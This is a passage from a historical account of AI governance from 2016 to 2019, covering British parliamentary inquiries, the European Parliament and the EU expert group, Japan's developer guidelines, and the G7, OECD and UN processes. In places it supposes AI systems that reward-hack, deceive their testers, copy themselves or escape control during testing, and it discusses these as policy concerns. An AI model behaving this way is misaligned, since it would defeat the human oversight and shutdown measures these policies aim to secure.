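Danzig's proposals needed a forum where American and Chinese officials could meet. By the end of 2018, the two countries had no publicly known official channel devoted to AI risk. They had a regular dialogue on diplomacy and security, which met for the second time in Washington that November, but the public accounts concentrate on matters such as the South China Sea and North Korea. Diplomats from both countries also attended the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

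The lack of a public record of talks on AI between the United States and China does not prove that there were none, because officials may have discussed it privately. Stronger evidence that there were none comes from May 2024, when the two governments held talks on AI in Geneva and China's foreign ministry called them the first meeting of their intergovernmental dialogue on the subject.

2018 was a poor time for coordination between the United States and China, which were imposing tariffs on each other's goods. Duettmann and colleagues mentioned the dispute as a reason to work harder on coordination. The same tension might have made a narrow exchange about accidents worthwhile, since Danzig's argument did not depend on friendly relations. The United States and the Soviet Union had set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after they nearly went to war over Cuba.

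## Parliamentary inquiries and government replies in the United Kingdom and the European Union

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on 12 October 2016, the same day the White House published its report on the future of AI. The European Parliament adopted a resolution on robotics in February 2017, and the House of Lords published a report in April 2018.

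Select committees in Westminster investigate a subject and make recommendations, which the government is expected to answer but does not have to follow. The European Parliament can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law, but cannot propose one itself.

### What MPs heard about general AI

The Commons committee opened its inquiry in March 2016, after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its policy on AI. The committee asked for comments on jobs, economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. It received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses.

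The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records the first hearing, on 24 May. Nicola Blackwood, the Conservative chair, began with Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" and asked what to realistically expect. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist speaking for the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, replied that general AI was "an extremely long way away".

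Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, brought up the *Terminator* films. Philip Nelson, chair of Research Councils UK, the partnership of public bodies that fund research, would not rule out a future like the one they show. But he thought if people used the technology well and regulated it properly, "those scenarios are headed off right away". This assumes regulators would know how to check such a machine. Jennings had just told the committee that engineers could prove what some ordinary software would do, but that nobody really knew how to do this in general for systems that adapt.

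Another Labour member, Jim Dowd, asked whether engineers could build into robots something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Rob Buckingham, who directed a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, replied that Asimov's own stories explored how the laws break down. His point was close to Bostrom's worry about badly specified goals. Nobody pursued it, and Blackwood soon ended the session by asking to be drawn back "from the apocalyptic abyss".

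The next panel included Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute. He told MPs that in several surveys the average expert gave general AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10 percent chance of arriving in the 2020s. He suggested that people who chose to work on AI might be optimistic, but that they also knew the technology better than outsiders. Blackwood put the 10 percent figure to the other witness, Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons. Moyes said he had no idea about the future of general AI. Much of the session was about autonomous weapons.

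Blackwood also asked Cotton-Barratt what legislators should be doing. He said it was too early for a definitive answer to many of the long-term questions, and that MPs "should not be trying to create one". He wanted them to write near-term rules that would still work if AI became radically more capable, because rules tend to stay in place once made.

He also wanted the government to support research on understanding advanced systems and aligning their actions with human interests. He said he would consider such work premature for most technologies, because it is easier to study something that already exists, but he made an exception for general AI because its effects might be so large. Reasonable people disagreed about how hard alignment would be, and he thought the government should not assume it would be easy.

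Cotton-Barratt took the danger seriously, but his advice was cautious. Like most of the researchers who wrote to the White House that summer, he asked for research and did not suggest that his government approach other governments. He came closest to this when he said that good British rules might set an example for other countries.

Cotton-Barratt's institute had been more ambitious in its joint written evidence with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute, which proposed a "Warnock-style" commission. The philosopher Mary Warnock had led an inquiry into the ethics of in vitro fertilisation in the early 1980s. Jennings also recommended that inquiry as a model, because it had led to a permanent regulator. But when an MP asked whether AI needed its own ethics council, Cotton-Barratt said that the one the government was already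 planning for data science was probably about right for now, and that the question might be worth revisiting in a few years.

### A commission that could consider limits

In its report, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee acknowledged the debate about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible. It quoted the warning by Hawking and his co-authors that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever", but did not say whether it agreed.

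The subject came up again, less obviously, in the chapter on safety. The committee was concerned that nobody had a reliable way to test systems that keep learning after release. It mentioned *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the work of DeepMind and Oxford academics on a "kill switch", which would let people interrupt a system without the system learning to prevent it. Bostrom recommended the same line of research to the White House. Like the American research plan, the chapter presented work that mattered a great deal for advanced AI as a problem for software engineers.

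The committee thought it was too soon to write regulations for the whole field, but it wanted careful scrutiny to begin at once. It said that verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety needed continuous monitoring. It also found that companies, professional bodies and the European Parliament were writing their own ethical frameworks, with no clear sign that they were learning from each other. Geoff Mulgan, who ran the innovation charity Nesta, had complained that it was "no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

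To fill that gap, the committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and members of the public as well as engineers. The commission would establish principles for AI and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression".

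That last phrase is surprising in an otherwise moderate report. The White House had discussed regulating products such as cars and drones, whereas the parliamentary committee asked for advice on whether to limit the progress of AI itself. The committee did not explain what it had in mind and may have chosen its words loosely. Still, the commission was to study "potential developments" as well as recent ones, so it could have looked at general AI without new instructions.

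It would have been a purely British body, however. The committee wanted the country to provide "global intellectual leadership", meaning that others might learn from British thinking, but it did not ask ministers to negotiate anything. Tania Mathias, the interim chair, also kept expectations low when she presented the report. Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) quotes her as saying that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars*.

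### The reply of January 2017

The Turing Institute wrote to the committee about the proposed commission on 21 October 2016, and the government's reply followed on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. The next day, the Royal Society (2017) published a reaction from the two scholars who led its data governance project with the British Academy. They welcomed the government's "signal that it will draw on expertise" in finding the best principles and regulation.

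Drawing on expertise is a much smaller commitment than setting up a permanent body, and the government never created the commission that the MPs had asked for. Instead, in the November 2017 budget, it announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The centre was to do part of the commission's job by advising on the ethics of AI as well as data, but the idea of limits to AI's progress was dropped. The committee had little opportunity to object because its inquiry had closed on 3 May 2017, when Parliament was dissolved for a general election.

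The MPs had reason to expect something like this. In its first written evidence, the government told them that lawyers, computer scientists, the national academies and others were discussing the wider effects of robotics, but it did not include itself among them. When the MPs asked about its own role, the government said it had a role "in managing and mitigating any risks that might arise".

Even a recommendation that the government accepted could go unimplemented. In March 2015 the science minister, Greg Clark, agreed to set up a leadership council for robotics and told officials to proceed. More than a year later there was no council. The government told the committee that "things have moved on since then", and pointed to a meeting of senior officials and a new coordinator in the business department. Since ministers had not set up even a council to promote a growing industry, which was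 easy to support, a commission asked to consider limits had poor prospects.

### Theresa May at Davos

The prime minister said more about international rules a year later. On 25 January 2018 Theresa May told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the new centre would work with other countries towards a common understanding of how to use AI safely and ethically. She also announced that Britain would join the forum's council on AI to help shape how the world governed the technology.

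May did not propose the kind of international commitment, based on worst-case fears, that Kratsios rejected at the White House less than four months later, though her tone was very different from his. Her example of a problem for shared rules to address was an algorithm that repeats its developers' biases, and much of what she said about AI promoted Britain as a place to build it. The World Economic Forum is a private foundation, so joining its council did not commit Britain to anything in its dealings with other states.

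### The House of Lords and its summit

The Lords appointed a committee on AI in June 2017, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones. Its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, came out on 16 April 2018. The peers distinguished narrow from general AI early on, then wrote almost entirely about narrow AI, in areas such as health care, jobs, data and the power of large technology companies.

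The peers suggested five principles for a code of conduct. The first was that people should develop AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity, which closely resembles the principle Bostrom had proposed for superintelligence. The last was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. This rule would be demanding for a very capable system, because a developer would need to know whether the system could deceive its testers. The peers presented it as a broad ethical commitment and did not discuss how to test for compliance.

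The main international recommendation of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, in its April 2018 report, was that the government hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019. Governments, companies, academics and civil society would take part on as equal a footing as possible and draw up a common framework for the ethical development and use of AI.

The peers' proposal was soft law and did not put general AI on the agenda. But it specified a host, a deadline and a result, whereas the White House had asked only for a strategy and a list of topics in its 2016 report. The British government could also have invited participants without waiting for anyone else to agree. If the participants had written a framework, they could have extended it to more advanced systems later, much as Erdélyi and Goldsmith hoped the organisation they proposed would develop.

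Two ministers, Gyimah and James (2018), sent Clement-Jones the government's response on 27 June, with a letter calling the committee's report timely and "well-informed". The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) opens with the economy. The government wrote that AI would raise productivity and help Britain lead the industries of the future, and that the first national "mission" was to use data and AI to transform the diagnosis and treatment of chronic diseases by 2030. It had three new bodies to support this: an Office for Artificial Intelligence, an AI Council drawn from industry, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The introduction does not mention general AI or a summit.

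Elsewhere in the response, ministers agreed more readily with the peers' proposals to promote AI than with those to restrict it. The peers considered it unacceptable to deploy any system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Where this was impossible, as with some neural networks, they said deployment might have to be delayed. The UK Government replied that too much emphasis on transparency could deter development and that transparency was prohibitively difficult in some cases, such as deep learning.

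This dispute was about existing products such as medical and financial software, but it had some bearing on superintelligence, whose opacity had worried the Global Priorities Project. A rule against deploying systems that nobody could explain would have been one of the few real constraints on superintelligence, at least in Britain. As ministers said, the rule would also have had significant drawbacks, since deep learning had produced most of the recent progress.

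On a smaller point, the peers thought the government should explain the risks of AI as well as build trust, and should not try to give the public "an entirely positive view" of it. In reply, ministers promised debate based on evidence, openness to public scrutiny and "a more constructive narrative around AI", but they did not take up the request to explain the risks.

The peers also objected to the Ministry of Defence's definition of an autonomous weapon, which covered only systems that could understand higher-level intent and direction. No existing weapon could do this, and the definition described something closer to general AI than to the missiles and drones that worried other countries. The peers said it was out of step with those countries' definitions and would make it harder for Britain to influence the international debate. The ministry said it had no plans to change the definition.

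The summit did not happen by the end of 2019, perhaps partly because Britain's departure from the EU took up much of the government's attention that year. Britain eventually hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

### The European Parliament's resolution on robots

The European Parliament came closer than either British committee to describing the danger that worried Bostrom, but it later removed most of the description. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg, wrote a draft report on civil law rules for robots. In one of its recitals (the numbered reasons that come before the requests), she warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and that, if people did not prepare, this might threaten their ability to control what they had created, and perhaps even the survival of the species.

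The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017, by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions. The final version of the recital kept only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. It dropped the earlier references to this happening within a few decades, to the loss of control, and to the survival of the species.

The shorter version was easier to vote for because it took no position on the date or the danger, so people who looked forward to superintelligence and people who feared it could both agree with it. Even so, it was uncommon for an elected body to acknowledge the possibility in writing. But a recital imposes no duties, and this one no longer gave a reason to act.

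The resolution's requests mostly concern machines in use or in development, including self-driving cars, drones, care robots and medical robots. The Parliament wanted rules on who pays when a robot causes damage, a register for some advanced robots, and a code of conduct for engineers. It also proposed a model licence under which designers would be asked to include kill switches. It encouraged international cooperation on the social, ethical and legal challenges, followed by regulatory standards set under the United Nations.

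The European Parliament's most important institutional proposal was a standing European agency for robotics and AI, which would have given public authorities in more than two dozen countries technical, ethical and regulatory expertise. Since the Parliament had just acknowledged that AI might surpass people, the agency could reasonably have monitored that possibility, among other things.

Public argument about the resolution focused instead on the Parliament's request that the Commission consider whether the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", legally responsible for damage they cause. In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics opposed the idea in an open letter. They thought it overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do and drew too heavily on science fiction. Their objection was reasonable, but it concerned who should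 pay for accidents and did not settle whether people could keep control of a much more capable machine.

When the Parliament asks for a law in this way, the Commission must propose one or explain why it will not. The Commission replied in spring 2017. It pursued liability, including a review of the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, but did not propose the agency.

### The declaration and the Commission's plan

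On 10 April 2018, 24 EU member states and Norway signed a declaration of cooperation on AI. Britain was among them, although it was negotiating its departure from the EU. The declaration treated AI as an economic and social matter, and the signatories agreed to work together on research and industrial capacity, the effects of AI on jobs, and a suitable legal and ethical framework. It was not binding, but researchers had hoped for several years to see a large group of governments make a joint statement on AI.

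The Commission followed on 25 April with a communication, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. The Commission wanted combined public and private investment in AI to reach at least €20 billion by the end of 2020. To show why, it compared private investment in 2016, which was roughly €2.4 to €3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5 to €9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1 to €18.6 billion in North America. Two months later in Washington, Lamar Smith cited Europe's plans as a reason for the United States to worry about its own position.

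The communication also promised ethical guidelines by the end of the year. The Commission gave the job of drafting them to a temporary group of outside experts, which was quicker to set up than an agency and had no powers.

### The longer-term concerns of the EU's expert group

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had 52 members from companies, universities and campaigning organisations. One was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The group published its draft guidelines on 18 December 2018 and asked the public to comment.

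Near the end of its chapter on ethical principles, the draft listed five areas of critical concern. Four already existed or seemed close: identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass as human, scoring citizens on their behaviour, and autonomous weapons. The fifth was "potential longer-term concerns", and the group's examples were machines with conscious experience, machines that act as moral agents, and general AI that improves itself without supervision.

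The group argued that the possible harm from these developments justified monitoring them and putting some resources into understanding them, even if they were very unlikely. This reasoning resembled the home-insurance analogy of 2015. The group, which the Commission had appointed, made the case more directly than the White House had in 2016.

According to the draft, the group's members did not agree on how far, if at all, the five listed areas, including general AI, raised concerns as described in the text. The draft includes a specific request for readers' views on this question. Because the disagreement covered all five areas, it is poor evidence of how many members doubted the passage on general AI.

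More than 500 people and organisations responded to the draft, and the group published the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. The group kept the passage but weakened it. The main text says that some long-term concerns are conceivable, that a cautious approach should consider them, and that they need regular assessment. The group moved the examples to a footnote, which says that some people consider general AI and superintelligence long-term concerns, while "many others believe" they are unrealistic.

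The footnote probably reported the group's opinions accurately, but it was a poor answer to the draft's argument because the group had already conceded that such systems might be very unlikely and had based its case on the size of the harm. To reject that case, the doubters would have needed to show that the probability was close enough to zero to ignore, or that studying the problem was a waste of money, but the guidelines do not include the doubters' reasons.

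Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, objected to more than the footnote. In a newspaper article that April, he wrote that he had worked on a set of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and that other members had insisted on removing the phrase. He had wanted to rule out in principle, among other things, AI that people could no longer understand or control. He blamed the number of industry representatives, who in his view far outnumbered the ethicists. This is one participant's account of a long negotiation, and a milder text may also have been the only one that 52 people would sign.

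The guidelines were voluntary for companies and governments. The group did not say who should carry out the regular assessments of long-term concerns. The agency that the European Parliament had requested two years earlier would have been an obvious choice, but the Commission had not created it.

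## From Japan's draft guidelines to the OECD principles

In April 2016, Japan asked the other G7 governments and the EU to agree on principles for AI developers, three years before the EU's expert group finished its guidelines. The idea then moved to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. In May 2019, 42 countries adopted OECD principles on AI, which left out the most specific parts of Japan's text on keeping control of AI.

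### Eight principles at Takamatsu

The proposal came from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which is responsible for telecommunications. In *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, Kozuka traces it to a study group of twelve engineers, economists and business representatives that began meeting in early 2015.

Two weeks before the G7 information technology ministers met in Takamatsu, the press expected strict rules on AI. The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) reported that Japan wanted rules "with which AI developers will have to comply", and that more and more people wanted safeguards against AI programs running out of control. The Japan Times (2016) expected the ministers to discuss eight principles for technology that gives machines humanlike intelligence.

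The *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, fits on one page and suggests that governments start discussing a guideline for developers to take into account. Its eight principles are transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. It defines controllability as "ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans", but doesn't explain how developers would do this or who would check.

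The ministry took the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as its model. This was sensible because the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines had influenced privacy laws in many countries despite having no legal force.

Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese minister who chaired the meeting, linked the proposal to general AI. In the *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2016), she noted that people expected AI to match human intelligence someday. She wanted the G7 and the wider world to pool their wisdom so that AI would contribute to human prosperity.

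Ed Vaizey, the British minister, called Japan's approach "very sensible" and offered to help refine the principles. Catherine Novelli, who spoke for the United States, praised the plan to bring another 1.5 billion people online and did not mention AI. The White House announced its own inquiry a few days later, so it may not yet have had a position.

The ministers adopted a charter, a declaration and an annex. In its list of the meeting's documents, the Japanese ministry lists the AI proposal separately, as "distributed material". The G7 agreed to keep discussing the principles with the OECD's help but did not adopt them.

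### What the 2017 draft asked of developers

In October 2016 the ministry set up the Conference toward AI Network Society, a panel of 34 members and four advisers, to expand the page of principles into a full text. Its members included executives from NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Google and the Japanese branches of IBM and Microsoft. Another member, Hiroshi Yamakawa, ran an AI laboratory at the company Dwango and chaired a non-profit organisation that was trying to build general AI modelled on the brain.

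The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017) came out on 28 July, eight days after China's national plan. It kept the eight principles and added one on collaboration, which was mainly about making different AI systems work together rather than about developers cooperating to avoid a race.

Controllability is the principle closest to Bostrom's central worry. The draft encourages developers to assess the risks before release, for example by experimenting in a laboratory or a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). These risks include reward hacking, for which the draft cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and unintended behavior that might emerge as a system learns from use. The draft also encourages developers to consider whether monitoring and warnings would work, and whether someone could shut the system down, disconnect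 it from networks or repair it.

The year before, Bostrom had recommended research on reward hacking and interruptibility to the White House. Japan now proposed that governments ask developers to consider both in practice.

But the principle itself had become weaker. In 2016 it was about "ensuring" control, whereas in 2017 developers only had to "pay attention to" it. The 2017 draft also dropped the words "by humans", and its commentary allows "other trustworthy AI systems" to do the supervising. This makes sense because people cannot check every decision of a very fast system, but the draft does not explain how a developer would establish that the supervising system is trustworthy.

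The safety principle covers only harm to people and property "through actuators or other devices", such as a robot's motors. It would not cover software that caused harm only by deceiving people, although other principles might apply.

The draft also exempts development in closed spaces, such as laboratories and secure sandboxes, partly to protect academic freedom. The exemption is reasonable for most experiments but riskier for a superintelligence, because developers might lose control of it during testing. The American research plan of 2016 had treated confinement during evaluation as an open research problem.

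### The objections

The ministry published summaries of the comments on two earlier versions, with the conference's replies, but the summaries omit the commenters' names.

During the consultation that ended in January 2017, one commenter argued that the controllability principle was unrealistic because nobody could be sure of stopping an AI system safely. The commenter wanted a principle that would help society decide which risks to accept. In its replies to the first consultation, the conference explained that the principles were not mandatory standards, and that developers should do what the technology allowed and be open about the limits of their control. A company could therefore follow the guidelines and still release a system it could not guarantee to shut down safely, as long as it admitted this.

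The consultation paper had suggested that an independent body of experts could certify AI systems using information that developers volunteered. A commenter warned that this might discourage development. The conference deleted the idea to avoid giving the impression that the government planned to make certification compulsory. Certification had been the proposal's clearest way for outsiders to check AI systems, and the later G7 and OECD texts did not restore it.

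Another commenter wanted to leave general AI out because it was a long way off and including it might restrict research. The conference refused and explained why in its replies to the second consultation. Experts disagreed about when general AI would arrive, and the technology was developing quickly in uncertain directions. Some experts thought narrow AI would gradually develop into general AI, which would make it hard to distinguish the two. People also worried that general AI might pose wider risks than narrow AI, and developers would need to respond to those worries to earn public trust.

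The conference also pointed out that the guidelines were not binding. This made it easier to cover a hypothetical technology, because a mistake would do developers little harm. The conference eventually added a note that the definition of AI applied mainly to existing narrow systems but could cover general AI, and that it needed further discussion.

One commenter wanted to ban AI systems from carrying weapons or copying themselves. The conference replied that the controllability principle already accounted for the risk of people losing control of AI that copied itself, but the published commentary does not mention self-copying.

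Some companies objected under their own names. According to Japanese press reports, the machine learning company Preferred Networks left the ministry's conference in 2017 because it thought the guidelines would hinder research. In *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018), a submission to another government council, the company wrote that the technical feasibility of general AI was not yet in sight. It wanted any discussion of AI rules to specify which systems it covered. That is good advice for writing rules, but it does not show that general AI should have none.

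The business federation Keidanren later objected to a companion set of guidelines on using AI. In *AI ガバナンス検討会の検討についての意見* (2019), it accepted that the guidelines were soft law but feared they would discourage companies from using AI. It also worried that the title might make companies think they had to satisfy every item, and suggested retitling the document as a discussion of issues.

The ministry did not speak for the whole Japanese government either. Kozuka describes a possible conflict between its work and the cabinet's plan for a high-technology society. The cabinet's AI principles, adopted in March 2019, have no separate principle on controllability. Ichikawa (2025) found that Japan's AI strategies put less emphasis on ethics and governance than those of other countries.

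### The G7 at Turin and Charlevoix

G7 ministers next discussed AI in Turin in September 2017, two months after Japan published its draft. They declared a shared vision of "human-centric AI" that would drive innovation and growth, and promised further discussion among governments, companies and others. They did not adopt Japan's nine principles. The United States joined the declaration, which did not require it to change its policies.

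The G7's leaders took up the subject at Charlevoix, Canada, in June 2018. Their statement, the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, contains twelve commitments on subjects including jobs, training, privacy and women's participation. The leaders promised to promote industry research on safety and assurance (ways of showing that a system will behave as intended). They also wanted companies to address safety and possible misuse when investing in AI.

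This gave safety research the support of seven heads of government, which it had not had at Takamatsu or Turin. But the leaders left the research to industry and set no goal for it. They also did not mention shutting systems down or keeping control of more advanced ones.

The American position was briefly confusing. Trump left the summit early and, after a tariff dispute with the Canadian prime minister, announced that he had told American officials not to endorse the main communiqué. The AI statement was a separate document, and the White House later included G7 statements on AI among its international work. There is little sign that Trump objected to anything in the AI statement.

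### How the OECD wrote its principles

Japan had been taking its ideas to the OECD at the same time. A ministry timeline from January 2017 lists an OECD technology forum in November 2016 and plans for a joint event with the OECD. Tsuchiya (2018), in a presentation on Japan's draft, mentions the OECD conference on AI of 26 and 27 October 2017.

In 2018 the OECD set up a group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. Its members included Osamu Sudoh, who chaired Japan's conference, and Susumu Hirano, who chaired the conference's committee on principles. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 and proposed the principles. Government representatives then negotiated the final text.

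The OECD's members adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* on 22 May 2019, together with six other countries: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, but members are expected to do their best to follow it.

The Recommendation contains five principles, covering inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It also contains five pieces of advice for governments, including on funding research and preparing workers.

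On safety, the OECD went further than Japan in some ways. Its principle applies throughout a system's "entire lifecycle", including design and testing, so it has no general exemption for laboratories. It also covers harm that is not caused by physical devices. Under the principle, developers and operators should keep records that allow others to analyse a system's decisions, manage its risks continuously, and consider foreseeable misuse as well as normal use.

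The OECD principles said much less about control. Under the principle on human-centred values, developers should have safeguards suited to the context, "such as capacity for human determination". The OECD did not mention reward hacking, shutdown, disconnection from networks or general AI. A company could still decide that good risk management required a reliable way to switch off its system, but the principles did not specifically recommend checking for one.

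The OECD also defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". This definition fits most ordinary software but accounts less well for the danger that a system might pursue something its developers never intended, because they specified its goal badly or because it learned the wrong goal in training.

The OECD later corrected both weaknesses. In November 2023 it removed "human-defined" from the definition. In May 2024, seven years after Japan had proposed paying attention to shutdown and repair, the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways.

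| Text | Safety | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's proposal at Takamatsu (2016) | Consideration so that systems do not endanger "lives/bodies" | "Ensuring controllability" by humans |
| Japan's draft guidelines (2017) | Consideration so that systems do not harm people or property through physical devices | "Pay attention to" controllability, including shutdown and disconnection |
| G7 ministers at Turin (2017) | No principle | No principle, but a vision of "human-centric AI" |
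| G7 leaders at Charlevoix (2018) | Promotion of safety research by industry | No commitment on keeping control |
| OECD Recommendation (2019) | No "unreasonable safety risk" at any stage of a system's life | "Capacity for human determination", where appropriate |
| OECD revision (2024) | Same general standard | Ways to override, repair or decommission a harmful system |

### American support and the G20

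The United States openly supported the OECD principles. Kratsios, who led the White House's work on AI, welcomed them as the first time that America and like-minded democracies had committed to common principles on AI. A year earlier he had rejected international commitments that were based on fear of worst-case scenarios. The principles fit that position because they were voluntary and mostly covered systems already in use or close to it.

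The OECD also advised governments to encourage internationally comparable measurements of AI research, development and deployment, which resembled what Brockman had proposed to Congress in 2018. Such measurements could have helped officials notice rapid progress towards general AI, but the OECD did not ask anyone to monitor particular milestones or plan a response.

In June 2019 Japan hosted ministers from the G20, a larger group that includes China and Russia. They supported the five OECD principles but only took note of the accompanying advice to governments, which included the passage on measurement. This was a significant step because China and the United States had now endorsed the same principles on AI safety, but it committed them to little. The G20 explicitly called the principles non-binding and set up no way for either country to check whether the other was following them.

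### A climate panel for AI

Canada and France wanted a new international body as well as principles. Their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which brings scientists together to assess published research and how certain its findings are, but does no research of its own. Governments then approve the summary line by line, which makes it harder for them to dispute the evidence later.

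A similar body could have been useful for general AI. In June 2018 Brockman and Persons gave Congress different views of how soon it might arrive, and the members had no agreed assessment to compare them with. An expert panel could have explained what evidence each side relied on and what would change that side's mind, though it might not have settled the disagreement.

In June 2018, just before the Charlevoix summit, Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau and French president Emmanuel Macron called for an international study group on AI. On 6 December, at a G7 conference in Montreal, the two governments published a mandate for the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The panel would bring together experts from science, industry, civil society and governments to analyse developments in AI and guide its responsible adoption.

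The panel's proposed subjects included access to data, privacy, public trust, the future of work, human rights, and law and governance. General AI was not on the list, although the panel could have considered it under a broad subject such as trust. The panel also differed from the IPCC, which does not exist to promote an industry, because it aimed to encourage people to adopt AI.

The United States was the only G7 country that withheld its support. The Trump administration objected that too much attention to regulation would hamper American innovation. The objection was surprisingly strong given that the body could only study and advise, but an authoritative report can create pressure for rules even when the body that writes it cannot make them, as the IPCC's reports had done for climate policy.

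During 2019 the sponsors renamed the project the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. Its emphasis moved from assessing evidence to practical projects, and the OECD agreed to host the secretariat. The United States joined in May 2020. Kratsios told the Associated Press that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threatened civil liberties.

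The partnership began on 15 June 2020 with 15 founding members: the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. Its main working groups dealt with responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. None was specifically about general AI, though a group could still have studied it. The partnership did not produce regular assessments like the IPCC's, and China was not a member. The United Nations did not create a scientific panel on AI until 2025.

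American membership made the partnership more useful, because the United States had many of the leading AI companies. But Kratsios's reason for joining made the partnership look like one side of a rivalry, and so a less promising place to negotiate restraint with China.

### Why soft law advanced

The OECD principles succeeded partly because governments could accept them without giving up much. Governments did not need to pass a law, admit inspectors or trust a rival. The American president did not need the Senate's consent, as he would have for a formal treaty. The OECD already had staff, committees and members used to working together, whereas Wilson's treaty would have required a new organisation.

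Contested points were also easy to drop or leave unsettled. The Japanese conference dropped voluntary certification after an objection, and the G7 issued statements without deciding what to do about Japan's principles. Negotiators seeking a treaty with inspections could not have given up the inspections so easily, because countries would have had little reason to trust the treaty without them.

Reactions to much smaller proposals suggest that a treaty would have had little support. Keidanren worried that the title of a non-binding document might make it sound compulsory, and the Trump administration resisted an advisory panel. Erdélyi and Goldsmith had good reason to think that countries would have to begin with soft law.

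They also hoped it would become stronger over time. The OECD principles partly support that hope. The EU based the definition of AI in its binding 2024 AI Act closely on the OECD's revised definition, and the OECD improved its own text on control. But AI had become much more capable in the years before these changes, and the principles remained voluntary.

They also did little about race dynamics. The OECD encouraged developers to manage the risks of their own systems, and governments to cooperate on trustworthy AI. It did not suggest what a careful developer should do if a less careful rival was about to overtake it.

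## The United Nations: weapons talks and general forums

In May 2014, two years before Japan took its principles to the G7, diplomats in Geneva began discussing whether armies should use lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The talks grew into the most formal process that governments ran on any danger from AI in these years. Governments never set up such a process for general AI. The UN also held broader meetings on technology, but participants had no power to negotiate.

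A weapon can be autonomous without being very intelligent. Some warships carry guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and delegates in Geneva disagreed about whether the talks should cover such systems.

### Why autonomous weapons had somewhere to go

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects, through separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and other types. Members can add a protocol without writing a new treaty. In 1995 they added one banning lasers designed to blind people, before such lasers were widely used. Opponents of autonomous weapons could therefore point to an existing treaty, a regular meeting and a precedent, all of which Wilson's proposed treaty on emerging technologies would have lacked at the start.

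They also had the support of an experienced campaign. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Addressing Concerns Over Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), more than 55 organisations had joined the campaign since it began in October 2012. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, had played a central role in the campaigns for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. The campaign's only demand of governments was a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, asked states to suspend work on these weapons, and that November the CCW's members agreed to hold a first meeting on them.

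Autonomous weapons also suited diplomats because existing law already covered conduct in war. International humanitarian law requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid attacks that would cause excessive harm to civilians. Military lawyers could ask how a machine would follow those rules even while they disagreed about what counted as autonomous. General AI had no comparable body of law, and companies rather than armies were doing most of the work on it.

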